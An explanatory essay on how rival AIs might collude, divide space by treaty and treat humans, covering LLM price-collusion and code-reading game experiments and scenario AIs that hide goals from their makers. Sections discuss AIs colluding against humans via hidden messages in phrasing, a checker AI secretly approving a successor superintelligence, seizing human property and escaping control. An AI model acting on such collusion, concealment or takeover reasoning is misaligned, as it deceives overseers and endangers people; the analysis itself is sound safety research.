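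### Collusion in markets

Agents that sell competing products have conflicting interests, because each could win customers by undercutting the others. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let language models set prices in simulated markets with only a few sellers. Without any instruction to collude, the models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the prompt substantially affected how high prices went. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that concerns about starting a price war contributed to the higher prices and that the results extend to auctions.

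Older pricing programs could do something similar, but they often needed long training and competitors could exploit them, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains. Language models don't have to learn each market from scratch.

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) comes closer to the idea of dividing up space. In its simulated market, language models run firms that decide how much of several products to make, and each product's price falls as its total supply rises. If every firm makes everything, they drive down each other's prices, but the language models divided up the market instead.

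Sellers can cooperate without trusting each other. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week if both keep prices high and 6 if both charge the competitive price. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 16 for one week, but then the rival cuts its price too and both earn 6 from then on. Undercutting gains the seller 6 once and costs it 4 in every later week. If the seller expects high prices to last at least two weeks after the first, it earns more by keeping its price high.

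Fear of a later price war sustains cooperation in the market experiments because the rival will still be there to retaliate. In a war, a successful first strike could remove the rival for good, leaving no one to retaliate. The experiments are therefore better evidence about a long standoff, in which neither side can destroy the other, than about a race in which one side might soon be able to. They do show that AIs can cooperate in a way that benefits sellers and harms customers, who have no say in it.

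### Games in which agents read each other's programs

Programs like FairBot can cooperate only if they understand each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models understand such code. They gave 12 models the code of 239 programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when every name in the code was replaced with gibberish. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

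Newer models would probably do better, but an error rate of roughly one program in eight is high when misjudging a single treaty could mean losing half the universe. The test also covers only whether a program is nice to a harmless opponent, not whether it would exploit a weaker one or punish a cheat.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the Chinese model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. After each ten-move game, each side saw the other's code and could rewrite its own. One group of copies had instructions only to maximise their score, a second to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third to deceive where it helped. The deceptive players tried more often to exploit their opponents but did not do much better than them.

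The researchers used the scores to simulate what would happen if successful types of player became more common over time. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest players or the deceptive ones could become a stable majority. In a less familiar game, where players collect coins and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, the players that played only to maximise their score displaced both other types. Cooperation may have lasted in the prisoner's dilemma because copying the opponent's last move, a simple and famous strategy, works well there.

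The ability to read code also mattered less than one might expect from the theory. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first game and much less afterwards, when they could rely on the opponent's past behaviour. An AI deciding whether to sign a treaty over space would have no record of how its rival behaves once the rival can safely cheat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention an earlier experiment in which learning agents that could see each other's strategies failed to settle into cooperation.

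In these games, agents with different instructions competed against each other, but the same model played both sides and the conflict ended with the game. A more relevant test would pair models from different developers, give them goals that conflict well beyond a single game, and let one of them gain by breaking a deal. Even then, the goals would come from a prompt the researchers wrote, whereas Agent-4 and Deep-2 bargain over goals they acquired in training and have hidden from the people who trained them.

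## How space could be divided and what a share would be worth

The AIs in the 2026 scenario agree to divide space into shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, but probes have to be sent to specific places. For the treaty to work, the AIs would also have to agree on which galaxies are within reach and where the boundaries between the shares lie.

### How much there is to divide

The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Light sent today would never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls the region within this limit the *affectable universe*. We can see much further than we could ever travel because the light reaching us from very distant galaxies left them long ago. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field, a photograph of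 faint and distant galaxies, have already passed the limit.

Probes would travel slower than light, so they would reach less of the universe than light could. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how many galaxies probes could reach at three launch speeds. The distances are as they are today, before the universe expands further.

| Launch speed (share of the speed of light) | Greatest distance | Galaxies within reach |
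|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million |
| 99% | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion |

Each probe would carry a machine of about 30 grams that copies itself from local material and then builds whatever its owner needs. Solar collectors made from the planet Mercury would power the launches, and even the design that needs the most energy would use only about six hours of their output. This estimate depends heavily on the machine's mass. If the machine weighed 500 tonnes, the launches could take up to 11,400 years. Probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light would need antimatter rockets to slow down at their destination, unless they coasted until the expansion of the universe had slowed them enough.

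Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. *A Map of the Universe* puts the number of these in the observable universe at about 170 billion, so even the fastest probes would reach only 2.4% of them. *If the stars were given out today* uses Ord's estimate of 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe. His estimate is probably higher than Armstrong and Sandberg's count of reachable galaxies because it includes fainter galaxies and sets the limit at the speed of light.

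The reachable part of the universe shrinks slowly. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year, a little less than one bright galaxy. A delay of a thousand years would put 0.00002% of the total out of reach, and a delay of a million years 0.02%. But launching at 80% of the speed of light instead of 99% would put more than four fifths out of reach. The AIs therefore have good reason to build fast probes but almost no physical reason to hurry, so if they do hurry, it will be because they are competing with each other.

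The solar system is tiny by comparison, but the AIs would have to divide it first. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that a country or company could grab enough of this energy to outgrow everyone else without a war. Solar collectors would power the construction of more collectors, so growth would start slowly and then speed up. In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, but most of the mass is removed in the last four. A rival that noticed only once the planet was visibly shrinking would have little time to respond.

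*3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a scenario in which a nation quietly builds factories in space until nobody can catch up. This would seriously hinder any deal, because a treaty over distant galaxies would be worthless to a party whose rival had already taken control of the sun.

### Ways to draw the boundaries

Clusters of galaxies seem a better unit for a treaty to allocate than individual galaxies. Gravity holds each cluster together, while the expansion of the universe pulls the clusters apart. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that the inhabitants of a cluster could stay in contact for trillions of years. Two powers that shared a cluster would be neighbours for all that time, whereas powers in separate clusters would eventually be unable to meet.

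**By direction.** Each party could take a region of the sky as seen from Earth. On the largest scales, galaxies are about equally common in every direction, so a quarter of the sky, such as a cone extending 60 degrees from its central axis, contains about a quarter of them. Probes would fly almost straight to their targets, so inspectors could check a launch by its direction. A probe could turn later, but a sharp turn near the speed of light would take an enormous amount of fuel. This method works less well nearby, where matter is uneven. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would fall within one party's region, and the Milky Way is all around us, so both would need separate terms.

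**By distance.** A party that cares about Earth might prefer everything within a certain radius of it. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the nearest quarter of the galaxies extends to 63% of the maximum range of probes. The other parties would have to fly through this region to reach their own, and they would bear the whole risk that probes turn out slower than expected. Suppose the parties assumed that probes would travel at 99% of the speed of light and gave one party the nearest quarter, which would extend 8.4 billion light years. If probes never got past 80%, they could travel only 7.6 billion light years, and the owners of the outer three quarters would get nothing.

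The parties could divide space by percentage, numbering every cluster and drawing lots in the agreed proportions. With millions of clusters, luck would almost cancel out, so nobody would have to agree on how good any particular cluster was. They would need a shared catalogue and somebody to check each launch against it. Or they could split the stars of every galaxy in the same proportions. Everyone would get nearly identical holdings but would have a border to police in every galaxy.

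If the parties value different things, they could divide space by auction, with each party receiving tokens in proportion to its share and bidding for clusters. Elara-3 might spend most of its tokens near Earth while Deep-2 bought the clusters with the most matter. The auction would need an auctioneer that everyone trusts, and bidders could collude. Deep-2 and Agent-4, as allies, could agree not to bid against each other and then share the tokens they saved.

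All of these methods depend on controlling launches. While every probe still starts from the solar system, one agency such as Consensus-1 could inspect them all. Once colonies can launch their own probes, that agency would have to watch billions of places.

### Policing across light years

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that nobody could enforce a treaty over such distances by punishing violations afterwards. Suppose a colony in Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away, broke the treaty. The news would take 2.5 million years to reach us and a fleet would take at least as long to get there, so the colony could enjoy its gains for at least five million years. Other galaxies might not help, since each could leave others to send the fleet and keep its own resources for defence.

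The need for punishment depends on whether attack or defence is easier, which nobody knows. Distance gives a defender some warning. A fleet travelling at 99% of the speed of light takes about 1% longer to arrive than the light from its launch, so the defender would have 25,000 years of warning for an attack from Andromeda, but only about five weeks for one from a star ten light years away. The defender could also use the full energy of its own star, while the attacker would have to bring its weapons or build them on arrival.

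But any fast probe could also be used as a weapon. At 99% of the speed of light, Armstrong and Sandberg's 5-kilogram probe carries as much energy as 650 million tonnes of TNT, about 13 times the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. A planet can't dodge, though a swarm of machines scattered around a star would be much harder to destroy. Defence therefore seems likely to have the advantage between galaxies, but less of an advantage between neighbouring stars. Earth would be hard to defend in either case. If Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are right that attack is faster than defence at home, the most dangerous time would be before anyone had settled far away.

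A colony that nobody could conquer might still do great harm. Forethought worries that it could torture vast numbers of minds or, if physics allows it, trigger a disaster that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Even if each colony is very unlikely to do either, one of them might, because there could be billions of galaxies with millions of inhabited star systems each.

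Forethought's remedy is for every probe to carry a superintelligent guard that stays stronger than anyone else in the colony. The guard would monitor large factories and stop any new probe that didn't carry a copy of the guard, but would otherwise leave the inhabitants to govern themselves. The idea comes from a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group recommends rather than predicts. Consensus-1 could enforce a treaty between AIs in this way.

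If all the guards were identical, one flaw could disable them everywhere. Suppose each design has a 0.1% chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, that is the chance of losing every colony. With a thousand independent designs, the chance that at least one fails is 63%, but each failure would affect only a thousandth of the colonies. Using many designs is better if a failed colony can harm only itself, but far worse if it can destroy its neighbours. Forethought says it would probably oppose the whole proposal unless there were strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

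### How a rush wastes resources

Without agreed shares, whoever reaches a galaxy first takes it. The economist Robin Hanson describes how such a race could lead colonists to use up resources just to stay ahead of each other, which he calls burning the cosmic commons.

Suppose two AIs launch probes at a galaxy a million light years away. A probe travelling at 99.99% of the speed of light arrives about 10,000 years before one at 99%. That shortens the trip by only 1%, but takes more than 11 times as much energy per kilogram. If both AIs use the extra energy, neither gains an advantage. Faster probes also need more fuel to brake. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion-powered probe would need a mass of about 14 tonnes to bring its 30-gram machine to a stop from 80% of the speed of light, and more than a billion tonnes to do so from 99%.

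Forethought thinks it is unclear how much a race would waste overall. In the worst case, colonists would hop from star to star, stripping each one to launch more probes. Those who stripped the most would spread the furthest, filling the universe with "locust" values that only favour acquiring and consuming more. Armstrong and Sandberg instead describe probes that would fly directly to their destinations, since a long trip takes little more energy than a short one and stops would only slow them down. Two or three stages would be enough to reach every star.

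If they are right, most of the energy for the race between galaxies would come from the solar system. Even a thousand times their estimate of six hours of the sun's output is only 250 days' worth. That is tiny next to billions of galaxies, but people on Earth need the sunlight. An AI that didn't care about them might be willing to sacrifice their planet to arrive first. A treaty that limited the speed of probes would leave each side with the same chance of winning and greatly reduce the energy the race used.

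### What a share is worth

The AI Futures Project treats the loss of three quarters of space as the loss of three quarters of humanity's potential. This is correct if value grows in proportion to resources, so that two galaxies are always twice as good as one. That view is natural for anyone who wants as many happy lives as possible, and for an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Ord similarly measures the harm of delay by the fraction of our potential that we lose.

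Most people don't value money like this, because a second million improves their lives less than the first. If value grows with the logarithm of the number of galaxies, each doubling adds the same amount. All 4 billion galaxies are then worth ln(4,000,000,000) = 22.1, and a quarter of them are worth ln(1,000,000,000) = 20.7, so losing three quarters of space reduces the value by only about 6%. The square root, used earlier as an example of risk aversion, lies between these two views.

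| Share of 4 billion galaxies | Value in proportion to resources | Value as the square root | Value as the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 97% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 94% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 79% |
| One galaxy | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 0% |

The logarithmic column depends on an arbitrary choice of how much space has zero value. Counting in galaxies gives a single galaxy a value of zero. If we count stars instead, at 100 billion per galaxy, the loss from giving up three quarters falls from 6% to about 3%.

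Suppose humans have a quarter of space and could fight for all of it, but would keep only one galaxy if they lost. If value grows with the logarithm of resources, they should fight only if their chance of losing is below about 6%. If value is proportional to resources, that threshold rises to 75%. An aligned AI could therefore accept a quarter or start a war depending on which view it uses, and its makers might never have told it which one to use.

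Forethought applies the idea of diminishing value to governments, arguing that 80% of a very large pie is much better for a country than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. This seems right for a government that wants its citizens to be safe and rich, since a small fraction of one galaxy would be enough for that.

It is less clear that each extra galaxy is worth less than the last to people who want to live as long as possible. Stars and other sources of energy eventually run out, so a person with a thousand galaxies could in principle live about a thousand times as long as a person with one. Extra years of life may not become less valuable the way extra mansions do. On the other hand, somebody who is already certain of a billion good years might not risk them for a 50% chance of three billion. Many people probably want only so much for themselves but as much good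 as possible for the universe as a whole.

### What moral trade could recover

Humans who held a quarter of space might get more than a quarter of what they want through *moral trade*, in which parties with different values each do something for the other's values and both end up better off by their own standards. Suppose Deep-2 plans to fill its half of space with research, and some of the computations involve suffering. If it could avoid the suffering by giving up 1% of its output, it should agree to do so in return for more than 0.5% of all space. Humans who cared a lot about suffering might gladly give up 2%.

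The gains would be much larger if the same matter could serve several goals. Suppose the three AIs found a design that achieved 60% as much of each goal as a design devoted to that goal alone. If they used it everywhere, and each valued resources in proportion to their amount, each would get 60% of what it could achieve with all of space. That is more than Deep-2 would get from its 50% share, and more than twice what humans would get from their quarter. A design that achieved only 40% would leave Deep-2 worse off than its own share would. Nobody knows what percentage is possible. A computer that works on research problems might also be able to run happy minds, but matter made into paperclips couldn't.

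Forethought gives an example of how hard such trades could be to enforce. Earl, on Earth, agrees to run computers that produce as much pleasure as possible, which Andy in the Andromeda galaxy wants. In return, Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. Both kinds of computer look about the same from a distance, so Earl can't easily check that Andy is keeping his word. By the time any news of cheating reached Earl, he would have worked for Andy for about two million years. A guard in Andromeda could check that Andy was keeping the contract, which is one more reason to send guards along with the probes.

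Parties would have to know each other's values to find these trades, and a rival could use the same knowledge to make threats. The guards would have to forbid such threats, or moral trade could leave things worse than a plain division would.

### When the shares belong to states or people

If the AIs faithfully obey their owners, the bargain is between those owners, and it starts from existing law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the Belfer Center's *Governing Outer Space* (2025) describes as the backbone of space law, forbids nations to appropriate space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". An agreement that reserved a quarter of the galaxies for the United States and its allies would seem to break it. Deep-2's half is harder to classify, because the drafters did not consider an owner that was neither a country nor a company.

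Lawyers already disagree about much smaller claims. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* explains that until recently most of them thought the treaty banned all ownership, private as well as national. Some now argue that companies may own what they extract. The Guardian (2025) reports that the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan license such extraction, while Russia and China defend space as common property. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step* (2023), if one claimant violated another's rights, the victim would have no court to turn to.

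*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes that countries agree on a reading of the treaty that clearly outlaws "seizers keepers". Forethought suggests adding a clause to new space laws that would require international agreement for any claim beyond the solar system. Few governments would object today, because few expect anyone to make such a claim soon. This would not restrain an AI that ignored the law, but it could set the starting point for AIs that obey governments.

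The same AIs would need a rule for dividing each country's share among its people. An equal split of 4 billion galaxies among eight billion people would give each person half a galaxy. *If the stars were given out today* instead considers shares in proportion to present wealth, so someone with no wealth would get nothing. Assuming Ord's 20 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars in each, and $500 trillion in private wealth worldwide, each dollar would bring four million stars and $25,000 would bring a galaxy.

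Present wealth could affect how space is divided even if nobody decides that it should. In a reply to *On Owning Galaxies*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues that an aligned AI would probably follow the rules its company gave it, including a rule to obey national law. He adds that the people in charge would mostly be rich, and that nobody would have much time to redesign the economy during the transition. Money and property might therefore survive and turn into claims on space. He presents this as one possibility among many.

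In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, everyone receives rights to space that they can sell, worth on average about a ten-billionth of the total. Some people buy up others' galaxies, so existing wealth affects who permanently owns the universe. Everyone is rich by today's standards, but some people remain far poorer than others forever.

Critics object that this permanent inequality is a choice and that a good future doesn't require it. They compare the tradable rights to the vouchers that Russians received for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. If more resources allow a longer life, people who sold their galaxies would also die much sooner than the buyers. And if everyone expects the distribution of wealth to become permanent once superintelligence arrives, they have a reason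 to take what they can beforehand and to oppose any safety measure that delays their gains.

The critics' main proposal is to forbid sales of space rights, much as many countries forbid the sale of organs. Another option is to allocate only the nearest thousand light years at first and leave each more distant shell to a later process. The supplement to *AI 2040* considers milder versions of both ideas, with a waiting period before people can sell and a schedule releasing 10% of space now, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. Anyone who made many copies of themselves in the meantime would gain from the later rounds, so the rules might have to count all the copies as one person.

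Someone who values space logarithmically loses very little by selling most of a galaxy, and might accept a house on Earth for it. A commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that most people would sell, because there wouldn't be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the rights, but this underestimates how far the price could fall. A buyer who values resources in proportion to their quantity would want as many of these deals as possible. Buyers and sellers would both be happy, but space would end up with whoever had the largest ambitions for it. Forbidding sales would prevent this but also block some moral trades, so a long waiting period looks like the better compromise.

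### Why a division could become permanent

Borders on Earth have moved many times, usually because one side became stronger. A division of space could remove most of the ways this happens. An enforcer like Consensus-1 would be stronger than any party that wanted to change the terms. Even without an enforcer, each owner would be safe once it had settled in if defence is easier than attack between galaxies. Eventually the expansion of the universe would carry the clusters so far apart that nothing could travel between them, and the owners could not renegotiate the division even if they all wanted to.

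The owners' values could also stop changing. Some commenters on *AI 2040* worry about giving large parts of space to religious fundamentalists, even under its rules against slavery and torture. Others reply that mutual tolerance has worked better than wars of religion, and that dogmas rarely stay the same for more than a few hundred years. But past dogmas changed partly because nobody could stop people from drifting away from them. A believer could tell an AI to keep him and his descendants faithful, and others might copy him to prove their loyalty. If the guards protected each colony from outside influence, its values would be more likely to stay fixed.

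Forethought recommends agreements that expire unless the parties renew them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, started with interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones began after five years and took four more. The temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. Something similar could work for space, since a delay of a thousand years would lose almost nothing. Forethought suggests that the guards could receive new rules from a legitimate authority and switch themselves off once the galaxies have lost contact. The authority would have to choose the rules very carefully, because rogue colonies could exploit any that were too easy to change.

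A temporary treaty is hardest to agree on when power is shifting, as it is in the 2026 scenario. If Elara-3 offered Agent-4 and Deep-2 three quarters of space for a century, followed by new talks, they would expect to lose most of it in those talks and might prefer to fight now. Elara-3 could instead make a small part of their share permanent and leave the rest open to renegotiation, but the permanent part would have to be worth at least as much to them as what they would expect to get from a war.

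## What claim humans would have in a deal between AIs

Humans would not automatically be a party to a deal that divides space. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that humans are less likely to be disempowered in a world with several superintelligences than with one, but a balance of power mainly protects those who are part of it. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance among themselves by dividing up Poland, which ceased to exist as a state in 1795. The peaceful outcomes in *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* likewise come from systems in which all the agents are powerful.

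A weaker party to a deal can still get something if it can make trouble for the others, if it can do useful work for them, or if one of them cares what happens to it. At present, humans could make a lot of trouble for AIs, and AIs depend on human work. Both may have changed by the time AIs are dividing up galaxies.

### What humans could threaten

Humans can stop any AI today by cutting its power, and no AI could run a chip factory without them, so an AI has good reason to offer them a deal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, expect such a deal to last only until the AI can take over. Similarly, two nuclear-armed countries can keep the peace because each could destroy the other, but that reason for peace disappears if one finds a reliable way to disarm the other.

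Bengio and colleagues compare superintelligences to an invasive species. A predator that wipes out its prey loses its food, but an invasive species competes with native species for the same place in nature and doesn't need them. Companies are explicitly designing AIs to do what humans do.

Humans might be worse off posing a weak threat to AIs than posing none. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks an AI would find it easier to kill humans than to monitor them well enough to prevent this. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagrees in the comments. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could guard against humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources, and have much less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble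 from them.

Christiano's position seems stronger if there is a treaty. Consensus-1 would have to watch for unauthorised superintelligences anyway, whoever built them, so watching humans too would take little extra effort. The AIs would then have less reason to kill humans, but humans would have no way left to threaten the AIs.

### Playing the AIs against each other

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that humans could hold the balance between rival AIs by helping whichever one treats them best. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) last updated in 2025, he argues that superintelligences could make deals by reasoning about each other's code, which humans can't do reliably. If there were 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, he thinks the 20 would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. If the 20 AIs split space equally,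 each would get 5%. Adding humanity as an equal partner would cut each share to 4.8%, and the AIs would want something in return.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, humans ask an AI to check another AI's design for molecular machines. The checker's secret goal is to make paperclips, and the designer's is to make staples. The designer could hide in its plans the code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs. A superhuman checker would recognise the offer and approve the design. Humans would then build something very like Consensus-1 without knowing it.

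Humans could try to outbid the designer. Suppose they promise the checker 1% of the universe for exposing the plot, and the checker trusts them completely. If the checker would get half the universe from a successful plot and nothing from a failed one, and is risk-neutral, it will expose the plot only if the plot's chance of success is below 2%. If that chance were 50%, humans would have to offer more than a quarter of the universe. If the checker also saw only a 50% chance that humans would keep their promise, they would have to offer more than half. Humans can probably outbid the designer while takeovers are very likely to fail, but not for long once the chance of success starts to rise.

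In *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying*, Ruthenis thinks AIs could unite against humans without reading each other's code. Powerful people who hate each other, such as rival oligarchs, often still work together to exploit the weak. Ruthenis attributes this to how easily they can communicate. Parties that talk constantly have more chances to defend their interests than a party that attends only an occasional meeting.

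He imagines a member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to play two colonising nations against each other. She offers to lead one nation's enemies into a trap if that nation protects her. The offer is sensible and she asks for little, so the nation considers it. But its diplomats meet the enemy's diplomats far more often than they meet her, and they hint at her offer to gain small advantages in other negotiations. The enemy works out her plan and makes a better counter-offer, and the two nations cheat her together. An AI might similarly drop a deal with humans because a rival offered it one more star system.

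Hidden messages would make it easier for AIs to plot against humans. Ruthenis points out that AIs could communicate through slightly odd phrasing or programming habits that only a superintelligence would notice. Humans could reward an AI for reporting such messages, but the first one it read might contain a convincing argument for joining the plot.

These arguments are weaker for the period before superintelligence. Rival companies have no reason to let each other's AIs read their code, while each company can inspect its own AI as closely as it likes. Also, good communication mainly helps a party get better terms. A party that still controls the power supply should get something even if it negotiates badly, because the others can't ignore it.

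### The comparison with colonial empires

European powers fought each other for centuries, yet they divided most of Africa largely without fighting one another. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming African coasts, and no African ruler took part. In 1900, eight rival powers sent troops to China together to put down the Boxer uprising. A Native American leader would have been disastrously wrong to assume that whatever laws kept the peace among Europeans would also protect any nation that signed treaties with them.

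Some countries did survive between the empires. Ethiopia stockpiled European rifles and defeated an Italian invasion in 1896. Siam remained independent as a buffer between British and French colonies, though it had to give up large territories to both. Humans could copy Ethiopia for a while by threatening to use nuclear weapons. Copying Siam would be harder, because two AIs with Consensus-1 to police their border wouldn't need a buffer.

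The comparison is too optimistic in other ways. Colonisers usually wanted the labour of the people they ruled, but AIs with good enough robots would not. Most colonies eventually became independent, partly because two world wars had exhausted the empires. Humans would have no such chance at independence under an enforcer that never grew weaker.

The comparison is too pessimistic about the powerful parties' goals. Africans had no influence over what Europeans wanted, whereas humans train the AIs and can try to make them care about humans. Even a little concern can matter. King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo as his private property until 1908, when the Belgian state took it from him after British and American campaigners publicised atrocities there. This ended some of the worst abuses, but the Congolese still had no say in how Belgium governed them.

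### What humans could offer in trade

Economists since David Ricardo have used the idea of *comparative advantage* to argue that the weak can always offer the strong something. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) explains it with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania 50. But if Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and exchanges them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours. Both gain, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

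The argument shows that trading is better than not trading, assuming both countries survive and keep what they have. It doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. An AI would never pay a human more for a job than it would cost to have another AI do it. Suppose an AI running on 100 watts could do the work of 50 people. One person's work would then be worth 2 watts. Both the person and the AI could gain from trading at that price, but the person would still starve, because a human body uses about 100 watts.

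Comparative advantage also doesn't rule out theft. Crops turn roughly 1% of the sunlight they receive into food, so it takes about 10,000 watts of sunlight to feed one person. Solar panels that captured 20% of that light would produce 2,000 watts of electricity from the same field. If AIs were as efficient as in the last example, an AI that seized the field could use that electricity to do the work of 1,000 people, while losing the work of only one. Yudkowsky points out that the labour of Native Americans wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land Native Americans lived on.

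Horses could still pull carts after the invention of the car, but their numbers fell sharply. Soares thinks the remaining horses exist because some people like them. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with humans once it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner.

Humans would be more useful in the early years, before robots could do most physical work. They could also live on what they own, as pensioners do today, so low wages needn't be fatal. Their safety would then depend on whether AIs respected their property.

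### Whether AIs would respect human property

Some people expect AIs to protect human property for selfish reasons. Each AI would want the law to protect it from theft by other AIs, and letting anyone steal from humans would weaken that protection. AIs would also be so much better than humans at making money that they could get rich legally. And each AI might expect newer models to overtake it, which would give it a reason to protect the property of the less capable. Similarly, most societies leave the savings of people over 80 alone, partly because everyone else hopes to reach that age.

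A simple model shows when this argument works. Suppose humans own a fraction h of everything, and n equally strong AIs own the rest, so that each AI has (1 − h)/n. If they seize the human share and split it, each has 1/n. But suppose the theft also undermines the law and gives each AI an extra chance e of losing everything. On average, each then expects (1 − e)/n, so a risk-neutral AI gains from the theft only if

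e < h

If humans own half of everything, the AIs should seize that half unless doing so gives each of them at least a 50% chance of ruin. If humans own 0.01%, a one in 10,000 chance of ruin is enough to deter them. Humans would therefore be safest with a very small share. This needn't mean poverty, since 0.01% of 4 billion galaxies is 400,000 galaxies.

The main objection is that AIs could agree to exclude only humans. European states mostly respected each other's property while taking land from Native Americans. AIs and humans are easy to tell apart, so AIs that robbed humans might barely raise their own risk of being robbed. If that added risk is close to zero, AIs would gain from theft however little humans own.

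A treaty between AIs could make this worse. Before a treaty, an AI has to worry about stronger rivals and newer models, so it has some reason to support a general rule against theft. Consensus-1 would guarantee each AI's share directly and stop new rivals from appearing. The AIs would then no longer need a rule that also protected humans, and humans would be safe only if the treaty mentioned them.

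Humans might also lose their property legally. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asks how a society could respect the property rights of dogs, since nobody could confirm that a dog had understood a sale. Superintelligences could similarly offer humans contracts that were legal but ruinous. The commenter suggests a guaranteed income, so that people who had signed away everything would at least get another chance.

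### Legal rights for AIs

In *AI rights for human safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose protecting humans by giving AIs legal rights. They think humans and misaligned AIs could otherwise end up in a prisoner's dilemma. Humans can switch off or retrain an AI whenever they like, so an AI with its own goals has a reason to disempower them first. Humans can anticipate this, so they have a reason to act even sooner.

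Under the proposal, AIs could own property, make contracts and sue people who harmed them. An AI could then pursue some of its goals by working and trading, and it would lose future income if it attacked its customers. Agent-4 in the 2026 scenario might have been less desperate to escape if it could have earned money and been sure of keeping it.

The plan works only while trade with humans is worth more to AIs than what they could take by force. One of its co-authors concedes in an online discussion that there are no guarantees, because humans and AIs might eventually have no mutually beneficial trades left. In the earlier example, the AI gains a thousand workers by seizing a field, and no contract with the farmer could be worth as much. Legal rights would let AIs build up wealth faster, which could make the plan stop working sooner.

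The proposal therefore seems most useful for AIs that are valuable to humans but cannot yet overpower them. It could give a misaligned AI a reason to wait, and humans could use the time to learn how to make its successors care about humans. It is less convincing as a permanent settlement.

### What it would cost to spare Earth

If humans can't threaten AIs or earn their keep, they depend on some AI wanting them to survive. That AI might not have to give up much. Earth has a radius R of about 6,400 kilometres and is a distance d of about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so the fraction of the Sun's light that falls on it is

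πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth's sunlight and still capture nearly all of the Sun's energy. The bodies of eight billion people need only about 800 gigawatts, or five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The AIs may lose more from delay. Christiano thinks pollution from rapid industrial growth is more likely than a lack of sunlight to make Earth uninhabitable. He guesses that an AI would have to slow down by about a month to keep the planet livable. By Ord's estimate, a month's delay would put about one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies permanently out of reach.

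A month's delay could hurt an AI far more if it has rivals. If its industry doubles every month, the delay leaves it half as strong as a competitor that didn't wait. Christiano thinks war between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, because the AIs might need to grow as fast as possible or seize resources from humans. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If Christiano is right, a treaty between AIs would help humans by removing the need to rush, even if it didn't mention them.

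### Whether a little kindness would be enough

Christiano argues that keeping humans alive would take so few resources that even a very slight preference for doing so would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, honouring gods they don't believe in and many other things. He thinks training shapes an AI's preferences in messy ways, so the AI might well care a little about the civilisation that made it.

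He also describes a reason for selfish AIs to be kind. In futures where humans keep control, they could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that spare people. An AI that has really won might not be able to rule out that it is in such a simulation. It would then give up little by sparing Earth, and might be rewarded for it.

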